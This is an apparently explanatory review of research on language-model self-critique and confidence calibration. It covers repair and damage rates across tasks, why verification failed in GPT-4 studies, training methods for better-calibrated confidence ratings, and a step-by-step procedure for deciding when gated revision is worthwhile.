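Stav and colleagues tested Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and "Gemini Pro", a label covering two models. Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro Preview during the study, so the researchers ran some of the tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro instead. Besides SAT, the tests were BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks), multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, and three word games. The repair and damage rates below are calculated from their counts of changed answers.

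| | SAT: repair rate | SAT: damage rate | SAT: change in points | BBEH multiple choice: repair rate | BBEH: damage rate | BBEH: change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 50% | 6% | +30.3 | 12% | 35% | −1.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74% | 0% | +18.0 | 20% | 38% | −0.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 68% | 0.5% | +14.1 | 11% | 8% | +3.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 58% | 0.7% | +22.2 | 27% | 23% | +5.8 |
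| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 100% | 0% | +3.0 | 25% | 3% | +1.1 |

Haiku's results show how much the task matters. It started with 75.6% of the SAT puzzles right, and the accuracy formula gives

$$0.244 \times 0.74 - 0.756 \times 0 \approx 0.18$$

With a damage rate of zero, revision can't lower accuracy however good the model already is. On multiple-choice BBEH, Haiku started at 35.0%, and the same formula gives

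$$0.65 \times 0.196 - 0.35 \times 0.379 \approx -0.005$$

Its accuracy slipped to 34.5%, because its break-even point was about 34%.

Review did surprisingly little damage on SAT, given that the prompt gave the model the role of a "strict, skeptical" verifier. Similar wording made models abandon right answers to everyday-knowledge questions. A model can confirm a right SAT answer by checking that every clause holds, but it has no comparable way to confirm a right answer about everyday knowledge.

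A rise in accuracy alone doesn't show that checking worked. On Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku's accuracy rose from 11.0% to 13.5% after checking, even though it changed 77% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected only 12% of its wrong ones. Accuracy still rose because so few of its original answers were right.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the SAT gain came from the critique itself. In the first prompt, Stav and colleagues told the model to analyse the formula and answer, while in the second they explained how to check each clause. Including those instructions in the first prompt might have prevented many of the errors. They also didn't compare revision with one or more attempts using the same amount of computation. Unlike the SAT procedure, the BBEH procedure had a separate critique step, which could explain part of the difference in damage.

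### Verifiability as a predictor

Stav and colleagues compared the gains from self-critique across BBEH's 23 kinds of task. They had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 score each task from 1 to 100 on verifiability (how easily someone can check an answer) and on how much reasoning it requires. Across the tasks, the average gain had a rank correlation of 0.65 with verifiability and 0.54 with required reasoning, but only 0.05 with first-answer accuracy.

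The two scores had a correlation of only 0.19 with each other, so they carry mostly separate information. The standard formula for two predictors gives the share of the variation in the ranking of gains that they account for together:

$$R^2 = \frac{0.65^2 + 0.54^2 - 2(0.65)(0.54)(0.19)}{1 - 0.19^2} \approx 0.60$$

That is a lot for two scores that don't depend on the model under test, but averaging the gains over five models removes noise and makes the result look stronger. For single models, the correlation with verifiability ranged from 0.13 for Gemini 3 Pro to 0.68 for Haiku, and it was statistically significant for three of the five.

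The verifiability scores are open to doubt. The two judges agreed closely, but that shows only that they understood verifiability in the same way. Zebra puzzles, which ask the solver to work out an arrangement from a list of clues, had the largest gain, 16.2 points, though the judges gave them a score of only 36. A complete arrangement is easy to check against the clues, much like a SAT answer, but if a question asks about only one position, the solver has to rebuild the arrangement before checking anything. The judges gave their highest score, 83, to a bracket-matching task that gained only 3.1 points.

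Tasks that scored low on both measures barely improved or got worse, with movie recommendation losing 4.3 points. So far, verifiability has better support than confidence as a predictor of where critique helps, but nobody has compared the two on the same tasks.

### Why GPT-4 failed at easy checks

Self-critique doesn't always help when answers are easy to check. In well-known tests from 2023 and 2024, a group at Arizona State University found that self-critique often worsened GPT-4's results on problems that are hard to solve but easy to verify.

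*Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) tested GPT-4 on Blocksworld, where a solver plans the moves that rearrange stacks of blocks. GPT-4 wrote a plan, judged it in a separate prompt, and tried again with its own feedback until it approved a plan or reached 15 rounds. Accuracy rose from 40% to 55%, and GPT-4 had approved 38 of the 45 final plans that were invalid. When a conventional program checked the plans instead, accuracy rose to 88%.

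That figure exaggerates how bad the checking was. The procedure stopped when GPT-4 approved a plan, so most of the final plans were bound to be ones it approved. A later test by the same group avoided this problem by giving GPT-4 a fixed set of 500 Blocksworld plans (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024, *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*). GPT-4 approved only 64 of 345 invalid plans (19%) and rejected 24 of 155 valid ones. The published accuracy of 71.8% implies 53 more mistakes than those counts include. Even if all 53 were approvals of invalid plans, GPT-4 would have approved 34% of the invalid plans, far below 84%.

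Self-critique failed in the opposite way on graph colouring, where the solver assigns colours to points so that no two connected points share one. Checking a colouring means looking at each connection once. In *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong*, Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) found that self-critique cut GPT-4's accuracy from 16% to 1%. GPT-4 produced a correct colouring at some point in 40 of the 100 problems but never recognised one. It usually claimed, wrongly, that two points of the same colour were connected.

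In the 2024 tests, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 valid colourings and approved 25 of 382 invalid ones. Its verdicts were right 72.4% of the time, which sounds respectable, but rejecting every colouring would have scored 76.4%. A yes-or-no verdict has an AUROC equal to the average of its success rates on right and wrong answers, which here is

$$\frac{0.042 + 0.935}{2} \approx 0.49$$

So GPT-4's verdicts on colourings contained no useful information, even though checking a colouring requires no more than reading a list.

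Stechly and his co-authors argued that a problem's computational complexity should be irrelevant to a model that works by approximate retrieval. Later results suggest a narrower explanation, that GPT-4 often didn't carry out the check.

The best evidence is Google DeepMind's *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025), which returns to Blocksworld with Gemini 1.5 Pro. The researchers prompted the model to critique a plan by looking up the conditions each action requires, verifying that they hold, and writing out the resulting state. For example, a robot arm can't pick up a block that has another on top, so the model needs to know where every block is at that moment. The researchers then removed parts of the prompt, using up to ten rounds of critique.

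| Critique prompt | First plan | After self-critique |
|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 55.7% | 79.5% |
| No definition of the allowed actions | 56.0% | 74.4% |
| No three-step checking procedure | 55.2% | 64.0% |
| No instruction to verify each action | 56.1% | 57.5% |

The model and the puzzles were the same in every row, but the gain fell from about 24 points to 1.4. The removals seem to be cumulative, so the last drop can't be attributed to a single instruction. The shorter prompts also led to fewer attempts, because the model approved its plans sooner. Even so, the experiment shows that the model has to do the checking, not just be given a checkable task.

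The full procedure also worked with some other models. On smaller Blocksworld problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 68.0% to 89.5%, and GPT-4o's from 42.8% to 64.2%. Gemma 2 27B didn't improve on Blocksworld, so the instructions help only models that can follow them. Bohnet and colleagues didn't compare these gains with those from simple repetition using the same amount of compute. In the Arizona group's tests, however, taking the most common of 15 plans raised GPT-4's accuracy only from 40% to 42%, which suggests that extra attempts without a check add little.

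### Models that can check but don't

A model that can check an answer may still not use that ability when it solves a problem. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) gave twelve models proposed answers to problems, including SAT puzzles. In some trials, the models only had to judge the proposed answer, and in others they had to solve the problem with the proposed answer in view. When solving SAT puzzles, the models adopted between 93% and 100% of the proposed answers that they had correctly rejected when judging them.

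These proposals came from outside the model, so this isn't self-critique, and the model judged proposals and solved problems in separate trials. But the finding helps explain the effect of the detailed prompts. Stav and colleagues' review prompt put the clause-by-clause check and the new answer in the same response, so the model had the result of the check in its context when it chose its answer.

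Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Can LLMs Judge Better Than They Generate?*, had two models answer questions about a passage of text and then judge their own answers. On three of the four question sets, the models answered more accurately than they judged, even though having the evidence in the passage should make the answers easy to check. While judging, they directed a third to a fifth as much attention to the passage as they did while answering, and they barely used the proposed answer.

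This is a worse result than it may seem. If verdict accuracy is the share of verdicts that are right and a is again first-answer accuracy, then

$$\text{verdict accuracy} = a - (\text{right answers rejected}) + (\text{wrong answers rejected})$$

with both rejected groups counted as shares of all answers. Approving everything would give a verdict accuracy of exactly a. A judge that scores below a must have rejected more right answers than wrong ones. If the model then replaced every answer it had rejected, and each question had only one right answer, accuracy would fall even if every repair succeeded. The exception was MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts from the text.

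The same baseline matters when judging looks easier than answering. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), models judged each step of their own solutions to hard maths problems, and their verdicts agreed with human markers more often than the steps were right. The models did detect some real errors, but only the difference between the two rates shows this, because approving every step would have made them equal.

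Newer models often check their work without being prompted, which leaves less for a separate critique to do. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine question sets, including SAT puzzles and Sudoku. They defined the gain from a verifier as the accuracy of the answers it approves minus the accuracy of all answers. If 60 of 100 answers are right and a verifier approves 54 right answers and 20 wrong ones, 73% of the approved answers are right and the gain is 13 points.

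Mathematical and logical tasks gained the most from verification, in line with the results on verifiability. But models gained little from verifying their own answers on any task, and more from using a verifier from a different model family. Lu and colleagues searched the models' first answers for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek-R1's, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. They suggest that models that already check their work while solving a problem gain less from checking it again. Gemini 3 Pro may be an example, since it got 97% of the SAT puzzles right on its first pass.

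### Choosing among samples

Some studies of self-verification ask a model to pick the best of several answers instead of revising one. In *The Self-Verification Cliff* (2026), Jain had models answer 86 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, eight times each. GPT-5.4-mini produced at least one right answer on 54.7% of the problems but selected a right answer on only 41.9%.

Jain presents this as a failure of self-verification, though selection still helped. The model recovered 36% of the possible improvement from having eight answers. If that improvement is measured from the accuracy of a single answer, b, then

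$$\frac{41.9 - b}{54.7 - b} = 0.36$$

which gives b ≈ 35%. Selection therefore added about seven points. It picked a right answer on 36 of the 47 problems where one was available.

AIME also shows that a formal problem isn't necessarily checkable. The answers are whole numbers, usually with no list of conditions to test them against. A model may have to solve the problem again to find out whether an answer is right, and it may repeat the same mistake.

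Jain's other findings depend on very few problems. A stronger model from another company improved selection by 3.5 points (three problems out of 86), and a weaker one lowered it by 2.3 points (two problems). The claim that the gap widens as models improve comes from comparing GPT-5.4-mini with Gemini-3.5-flash. Gemini-3.5-flash had the larger gap, but it also recovered a larger share of the possible improvement, 43%.

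Choosing among answers requires a different kind of discrimination from deciding which answers to revise. A revision gate compares answers to different questions, so it can work by sending back every answer to a hard question. A model that gave 95% to every answer on easy problems and 40% to every answer on hard ones might have a high AUROC, but its ratings would be no help in choosing among eight answers to the same question. Unlike selection, revision can also produce a right answer that none of the samples contained.

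Models judge answers more easily when they can see the alternatives. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) compared three ways of testing Qwen3 models on MMLU-Pro questions. The models did best when they chose from the full list of options. They did worse, by about the same amount, both when they answered without options and when they judged each option separately as true or false. The true-or-false test was strict, because one mistaken verdict made the whole question wrong. A model whose verdicts were independent and each 97% accurate would get only 74% of ten-option questions right. Still, critiquing a single answer is closer to that test than to multiple choice, so success at picking the best of several answers may overstate a model's ability to criticise one.

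### Whether stronger models make deeper errors

The kind of mistake a model made may also predict whether checking can fix it. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* attributes deeper errors to stronger models. These are mistakes such as misreading a problem, as opposed to arithmetic slips that a second look can fix. The study tested each model on 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems and sent only the wrong answers for correction.

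| | First-answer accuracy | Errors the model flagged as wrong | Errors repaired | Share labelled as calculation errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 94.0% | 57% | 5 of 30 (17%) | 22% |
| GPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 82% | 45 of 168 (27%) | 62% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 10% | 43 of 148 (29%) | 37% |

The difference in repair rates, which the paper calls a paradox, could easily be due to chance. DeepSeek would have matched the other two models with three or four more repairs, and the confidence intervals overlap.

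The error types don't explain the pattern either. Calculation errors made up a larger share of GPT-3.5's errors than of Claude's. If they were easier to repair, GPT-3.5 should have repaired clearly more of its errors than Claude, but it repaired slightly fewer. If each type of error had the same repair rate in every model, the GPT-3.5 and Claude results would imply rates of about 23% for calculation errors and 33% for the rest, which would make calculation errors harder to repair. At those rates, DeepSeek, whose errors were mostly deep, should have repaired about 30%.

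The models labelled their own errors, which is questionable because they had failed to notice those errors. DeepSeek's labels can't cover all 30 of its errors, since no whole number out of 30 rounds to the 44% reported for misread problems. The three reported shares match four, three and two errors out of nine.

On this evidence, confidence doesn't explain the repair rates any better. The models had to rate their confidence as high, medium or low in the detection task, but the paper doesn't report the ratings. The nearest substitute is the models' verdicts, which don't track repairs, since Claude flagged the fewest errors but repaired the largest share. The flagging rates don't measure how well a model tells right answers from wrong ones, because the study tested detection only on wrong answers and a model that called everything wrong would have scored 100%. The study also doesn't report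 how often the models spoiled right answers. For DeepSeek, spoiling six of its 470 right answers would have outweighed its five repairs.

The evidence for a difference between the models is better when they had up to three rounds to check and solve again. GPT-3.5 then repaired 68% of its errors and Claude 61%, but DeepSeek only 20%. A strong model's remaining errors may tend to persist because it has already avoided the ones that a fresh attempt would fix. Mistakes in the answer key would produce the same pattern, since revision can't repair an answer that was already right.

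If an error's depth means how persistently the model makes it, depth isn't really separate from confidence. A mistake that the model makes on every run gets the highest score for agreement among samples, and the model will probably repeat it when it solves the problem again. Researchers could test this by sampling each problem several times before the critique and checking whether the errors with high agreement are the ones that survive. They would also need to separate problems by how easily answers can be checked, because even a persistent mistake on a SAT puzzle breaks a clause that the model can find.

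## Training and prompting for better confidence and better revision

A developer can try to make self-critique more useful by improving the confidence ratings, the critique itself, or both. The ratings are easier to improve because a program can score them against an answer key. Some methods only rescale the ratings, so a gate that selects the lowest-rated answers for critique still picks the same ones. Only methods that change how the answers rank can help the gate find more of the errors.

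### Fine-tuning on the model's own consistency

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B (trained them further on examples of the desired output) to state better confidence ratings. They sampled several answers to each training question, measured how much the answers agreed, and set the target rating to how often answers with that level of agreement were right. For example, if answers with 60% agreement were right 45% of the time, the model learned to give the most common answer with a rating of about 0.45. After training, the model needs only one run to produce a rating.

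The training questions came from MMLU-Pro, GSM8K and TriviaQA, which cover academic subjects, maths and trivia. On new questions from the same sets, GPT-4.1-mini improved on both ECE and AUROC. On GSM8K, its ECE fell from 0.75 to 0.04 and its AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.76. An overconfident model with an ECE of 0.75 gets at most about a quarter of the questions right, so GPT-4.1-mini was probably answering these problems without working through them. A model that reasons first might gain less from the training.

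The researchers also trained models to pick which of two questions they were more likely to answer correctly. They tested the trained models on medical cases, legal reasoning and common misconceptions, none of which were in the training data.

| GPT-4.1-mini | ECE before | ECE, ratings training | ECE, both skills | AUROC before | AUROC, ratings training | AUROC, both skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
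| Medicine | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Law | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Misconceptions | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

Accuracy barely changed, so the higher AUROC reflects better confidence ratings for much the same answers. Training on both skills significantly improved AUROC in all three new domains. On the misconceptions, the ranking improved but ECE got somewhat worse, so a confidence cutoff chosen in the training domains might not suit a new domain even where the ranking carries over.

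Training a model to rate its confidence in single answers mostly did not improve its ability to compare its confidence in two answers, or vice versa. After training on comparisons alone, the AUROC of GPT-4.1-mini's single ratings was unchanged in law and slightly lower in medicine. Training on ratings alone didn't improve most comparisons either. The exception was on pairs of medical questions where the model got exactly one right. It picked that one 74% of the time, up from 66%. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the model learns the two skills separately. Training on both improved Llama's single ratings in new domains but not its comparisons.

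This method has the same weakness as measuring agreement directly, because an answer the model gives on every run gets roughly the same target whether it is right or wrong. The researchers describe their targets as based on consistency rather than correctness, but they still need labelled answers to turn agreement into a rating.

### Rewards based on a scoring rule

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring outputs more likely. If the score depends only on whether the answer is right, the rating doesn't affect it. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, instead used a reward based on the Brier score:

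$$R = 2py - p^2 = y - (p-y)^2$$

Here p is the stated confidence, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second form shows that the reward is one point for a right answer minus the squared error of the rating. If the answer has a true probability q of being right, the expected reward is

$$E[R] = 2pq - p^2 = q^2 - (p-q)^2$$

Suppose a model's expected reward is q² − (p − q)², where p is its stated confidence and q is the probability that its answer is correct. The last term is zero only when p = q, so the model gets the highest expected reward by stating the true probability. If q = 0.6, the expected reward is 0.36 for a rating of 60%, 0.27 for 90%, and 0.20 for 100%. The q² term also rewards the model for improving its answers.

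Wu and colleagues derive this reward by considering users who accept different levels of risk. A user with threshold t sees the answer only if p is at least t. A right answer that is shown earns 1, a wrong one earns −1, and a withheld answer earns 2t − 1. Averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives, for a right answer,

$$\int_0^p 1\,dt + \int_p^1 (2t-1)\,dt = 2p - p^2$$

and the same calculation gives −p² for a wrong one. The team had first tried stating the threshold in the prompt and training the model to refuse when its confidence was too low. That failed, because the model refused about equally often whatever the threshold was.

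Training with the new reward on maths problems raised the AUROC of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 0.715 to 0.902 and its accuracy from 29.1% to 39.5% on a set of 100 very hard problems. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only correctness, reached an AUROC of 0.786 and an accuracy of 36.1%, so the new reward accounts for only part of the gain.

They then tested the maths-trained model on SimpleQA without further training. AUROC rose from 0.561 to 0.704, although accuracy fell from 6.2% to 5.8%. This suggests the better ranking carried over from maths to factual recall. But the test did not include the stated ratings of the model trained only for correctness, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the scoring rule.

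Calibration on SimpleQA also improved but remained poor. A smoothed version of ECE fell from 0.821 to 0.459. With an accuracy of 5.8%, that implies an average rating of around 50%. A model with the same accuracy that rated every answer at 6% would have had an ECE near zero. Wu and colleagues describe the result as on par with Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It is close to Gemini's 0.451 but clearly worse than Grok's 0.307.

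They also trained the model to rate each step of a solution, using only the correctness of the final answer as feedback. When they used the lowest step rating as the rating for the whole solution, AUROC for individual steps rose from 0.617 to 0.788, with GPT-5 judging which steps were right. Ratings like these could be used to choose which step to critique first.

### Confidence as a trigger for retrieval

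Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on factual questions with a similar reward. The main text gives the reward as p, the model's stated confidence, for a right answer and −p for a wrong one. This would not work as intended, because the expected reward is p(2q − 1), where q is the probability that the answer is right. The best rating would therefore be 100% whenever the answer is more likely right than wrong, and 0% whenever it is less likely. The appendix gives the Brier-type reward as the final design. The trained model used seven different ratings, which also suggests that they used the Brier version.

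The researchers compared their method with simpler ones on 500 questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles.

| | Exact-match accuracy | ECE | Wrong answers rated above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 24.5% | 0.357 | 88.5% |
| P(True) | 24.4% | 0.340 | 39.7% |
| Temperature scaling | 24.5% | 0.185 | 69.4% |
| Fine-tuning on target ratings | 21.1% | 0.226 | 7.3% |
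| Scoring-rule reward | 27.4% | 0.036 | 3.2% |

Temperature scaling achieved more than half of the reduction in ECE without changing the order of the answers by confidence. When the model attempted the same questions repeatedly, the correlation between its rating and its share of correct attempts rose from 0.18 to 0.52 after training with the reward. This is better evidence than the reduction in ECE that the ratings became more useful for a gate.

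The 0.036 is also one of the paper's best results. Another table gives the same two accuracy figures, but an ECE of 0.647 before training and 0.133 after. Across all five question sets, ECE fell from 0.408 to 0.119. Judging by its average ratings for right and wrong answers, the trained model was still about 16 points overconfident on the Wikipedia questions and 21 points underconfident on TriviaQA. All five sets test factual knowledge, so the experiment doesn't show whether the gain would carry over to maths or law.

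Guo and colleagues then used the ratings to decide when the model should search for documents and use them to revise its answer.

| | Exact-match accuracy | Questions with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, no retrieval | 25.9% | 0% |
| Untrained model, always retrieving | 28.4% | 100% |
| Untrained model, using its own ratings | 21.8% | 13.1% |
| DRAGIN, an earlier retrieval method | 32.7% | 76.8% |
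| Trained model, using its own ratings | 41.6% | 48.1% |

The trained model did best and retrieved documents for fewer than half of the questions. But choosing better when to retrieve can't explain the whole gain. On the Natural Questions dataset, the trained system scored 52.4% while retrieving for only 25% of the questions, and the untrained model scored 29.2% without retrieval. For retrieval to account for that 23.2-point gap, about 93% of the searches would have had to turn a wrong answer into a right one. Yet retrieving for every question lowered the untrained model's score to 25.4%.

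Training must therefore have raised the exact-match score of the first answers. On a looser measure of accuracy, the model improved only from 46.5% to 48.2% on this set, so it may mostly have learned to phrase its answers in the form that exact-match grading requires. A fair test would score the trained model with no retrieval and with constant retrieval.

The team also trained a model to write an uncertainty marker in the middle of its reasoning. The reward was 5 for a right answer without the marker, 3.5 for a right answer with it, 0 for a wrong answer with it, and −2 for a wrong answer without it. Using the marker pays when

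$$3.5q > 5q - 2(1-q), \quad\text{or}\quad q < \tfrac{4}{7} \approx 57\%$$

The reward therefore builds a cutoff into the model. Revision raises accuracy on average when the probability that an answer is right is below r/(r + d), where r is the repair rate and d is the damage rate. This cutoff therefore suits a revision procedure whose repair rate is about a third higher than its damage rate, and a procedure with a different ratio would need different rewards. In one test, the model marked 76% of its wrong answers and about 36% of its right ones. Its accuracy was 46.6%, so revising only the marked answers would raise accuracy if the damage rate among them were less than about 2.4 times the repair rate.

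### Learning from critiques of confidence

Critiques can also be used to train models to rate their confidence. In *CritiCal* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a model answered 2,000 questions and rated its confidence. GPT-4o then compared each answer with a reference solution and wrote a critique explaining whether the rating was too high or too low. The researchers fine-tuned the model to produce these critiques when given the question, its answer and its rating.

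The researchers tested two models with about 7 billion parameters, Qwen 2.5 and a version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The method made almost no difference on single-fact questions. It worked better on StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions require several facts. On that dataset, Qwen's ECE fell from 0.226 to 0.179 and its AUROC rose from 0.612 to 0.644. The researchers also tested whether training on StrategyQA helped with altered competition maths problems.

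| Results on maths | ECE | AUROC | First-answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | 0.609 | 0.571 | 37.8% |
| Qwen, trained on maths | 0.588 | 0.593 | 40.0% |
| Qwen, trained on StrategyQA | 0.571 | 0.593 | 42.2% |
| DeepSeek version, untrained | 0.480 | 0.274 | 65.1% |
| DeepSeek version, trained on maths | 0.432 | 0.328 | 69.1% |
| DeepSeek version, trained on StrategyQA | 0.434 | 0.350 | 69.1% |

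The gains carried over to the new domain, but the ratings remained poor. With an AUROC of 0.350, the model still tended to rate its wrong answers higher than its right ones, so revising only the low-rated answers would do worse than choosing answers to revise at random.

Zong and colleagues emphasise that the DeepSeek version ended up better calibrated on maths than its teacher, GPT-4o. Its ECE was lower, but it had been lower before any training too, and the student solved many more of the problems. GPT-4o's ratings were far better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.683.

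The same paper tested self-critique by prompting alone. The untrained models reviewed their reasoning and could change both the answer and the rating. One review changed accuracy by between −2.2 and +2.6 points across two models, three question sets and two ways of asking for a rating, and raised it in only four of the 12 cases. With further rounds of review, the ratings generally got worse on factual questions and slightly better on maths.

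A simpler change to the prompt may improve the ratings more. Zong and colleagues compared asking for confidence in the answer with asking for uncertainty about the question as a whole. Asking about the answer worked better for multiple-choice questions, while asking about the question gave a lower expected calibration error (ECE) for open-ended ones.

### Steering the rating from inside

Steering changes a model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. Miao and Ungar found that information about accuracy and stated confidence lie in nearly perpendicular directions in a model's activations, so they read the accuracy information and use it to adjust the stated confidence. To find a steering direction, they compared the activations behind high and low confidence ratings of the same question, using 11 prompts that encouraged different levels of confidence.

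Mistral 7B's average confidence rating on maths problems ranged from 23% to 99%, depending on how much of this direction was subtracted or added. A direction found using only maths problems also changed ratings on general knowledge, trivia and misconceptions, though much less in Qwen than in the other two models.

Steering can change a model's ratings in a new domain, but it doesn't determine what they should be. Steering every answer with the same strength mostly shifts the ratings up or down together. Miao and Ungar's full procedure therefore uses a probe to estimate the chance of success on each question, then steers the stated rating towards that estimate. They report that this improves calibration by a factor of 4 to 7. It can also improve the ranking of answers, but only as far as the probe's estimates are informative in that domain.

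Steering a model lowered its accuracy when it solved a problem and rated its confidence in the same run, so Miao and Ungar ask for the rating in a separate run. This doesn't change the answer, so any mistakes in it remain.

### Whether better ratings led to better revision

The experiments on trained models measured only first answers and their ratings, not second answers written after self-critique, so it is unknown whether any of this training makes self-critique more accurate. The retrieval test comes closest to measuring this, but its new information came from documents rather than self-critique.

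Training a model on confidence ratings may not improve the critique itself. Guo and colleagues compared their model before and after such training and found that its predictions changed mostly for the digits of the rating and stayed largely the same for the reasoning text. A model that gives more accurate ratings but reasons as before would presumably write much the same critique. The benefit would then have to come from an outside program that uses the rating to decide which answers to revise.

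The earlier formulas give a rough estimate of how large that benefit could be. Under the assumptions of the earlier example with normal curves, the rise in AUROC on medical questions from 0.71 to 0.79 would increase the best possible gain from gated revision from about 0.5 to 2.1 points when first-answer accuracy is 50%. At 70% accuracy, the best possible gain would increase from almost nothing to 0.4 points.

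### A procedure for each domain

Since no remedy removes the differences between domains, a developer has to measure each one separately.

1. Collect labelled questions from the domain, including enough that the model gets wrong. With 100 wrong answers, a measured repair rate of 30% is uncertain by about 9 points either way. If none of 100 right answers is spoiled, the true damage rate could still be about 3%.
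2. Record the first answer, its confidence rating and the revised answer for every question, using the same prompts as the finished system. Let the model reason before its first answer, and check by hand a sample of the answers that the grading program marks as wrong.
3. Calculate first-answer accuracy a, repair rate r, damage rate d and AUROC. Compare the result of revision with a second attempt that uses the same amount of computation but no critique.
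4. Calculate (1 − a)r, the most that any gate could gain from these revisions. If this is less than the smallest gain that would justify the cost, don't use self-critique.
5. Otherwise, calculate the gain from revising everything, (1 − a)r − ad. Then try different confidence cutoffs on half of the questions and test the best one on the other half. Use the gate only if it beats revising everything on that second half.
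6. If many errors remain because the model rarely finds the right answer, try external feedback and measure r and d again.

The following made-up figures show how the choice can differ for a single model, assuming a gain must be at least one point to be worthwhile.

| | a | r | d | AUROC | Revising everything | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | 75% | 60% | 1% | 0.55 | +14.3 points | Full revision |
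| Medical questions | 60% | 30% | 20% | 0.78 | 0 | Gated revision |
| Obscure facts | 40% | 3% | 5% | 0.80 | −0.2 points | External feedback |
| Simple arithmetic | 97% | 20% | 1% | 0.70 | −0.4 points | No revision |

On the logic puzzles, the confidence ratings are nearly useless, but revision spoils so few right answers that the model can revise everything. On the medical questions, revising everything spoils as many answers as it fixes. Revising only the answers rated below a cutoff would gain 4.8 points if the cutoff caught 60% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones, provided revision fixes wrong answers and spoils right ones at the same rates below the cutoff as above it.

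For the obscure facts, the ratings identify errors well, but even a perfect gate would gain only 1.8 points because the model corrects so few errors. The ratings are more useful for deciding when to look up these facts. External feedback may need a gate too, since the score of Guo and colleagues' untrained model on TriviaQA fell from 54.8% to 43.0% when it retrieved documents for every question.

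A new version of the model or a reworded prompt can change all four numbers, so the developer should repeat the measurements after either change.
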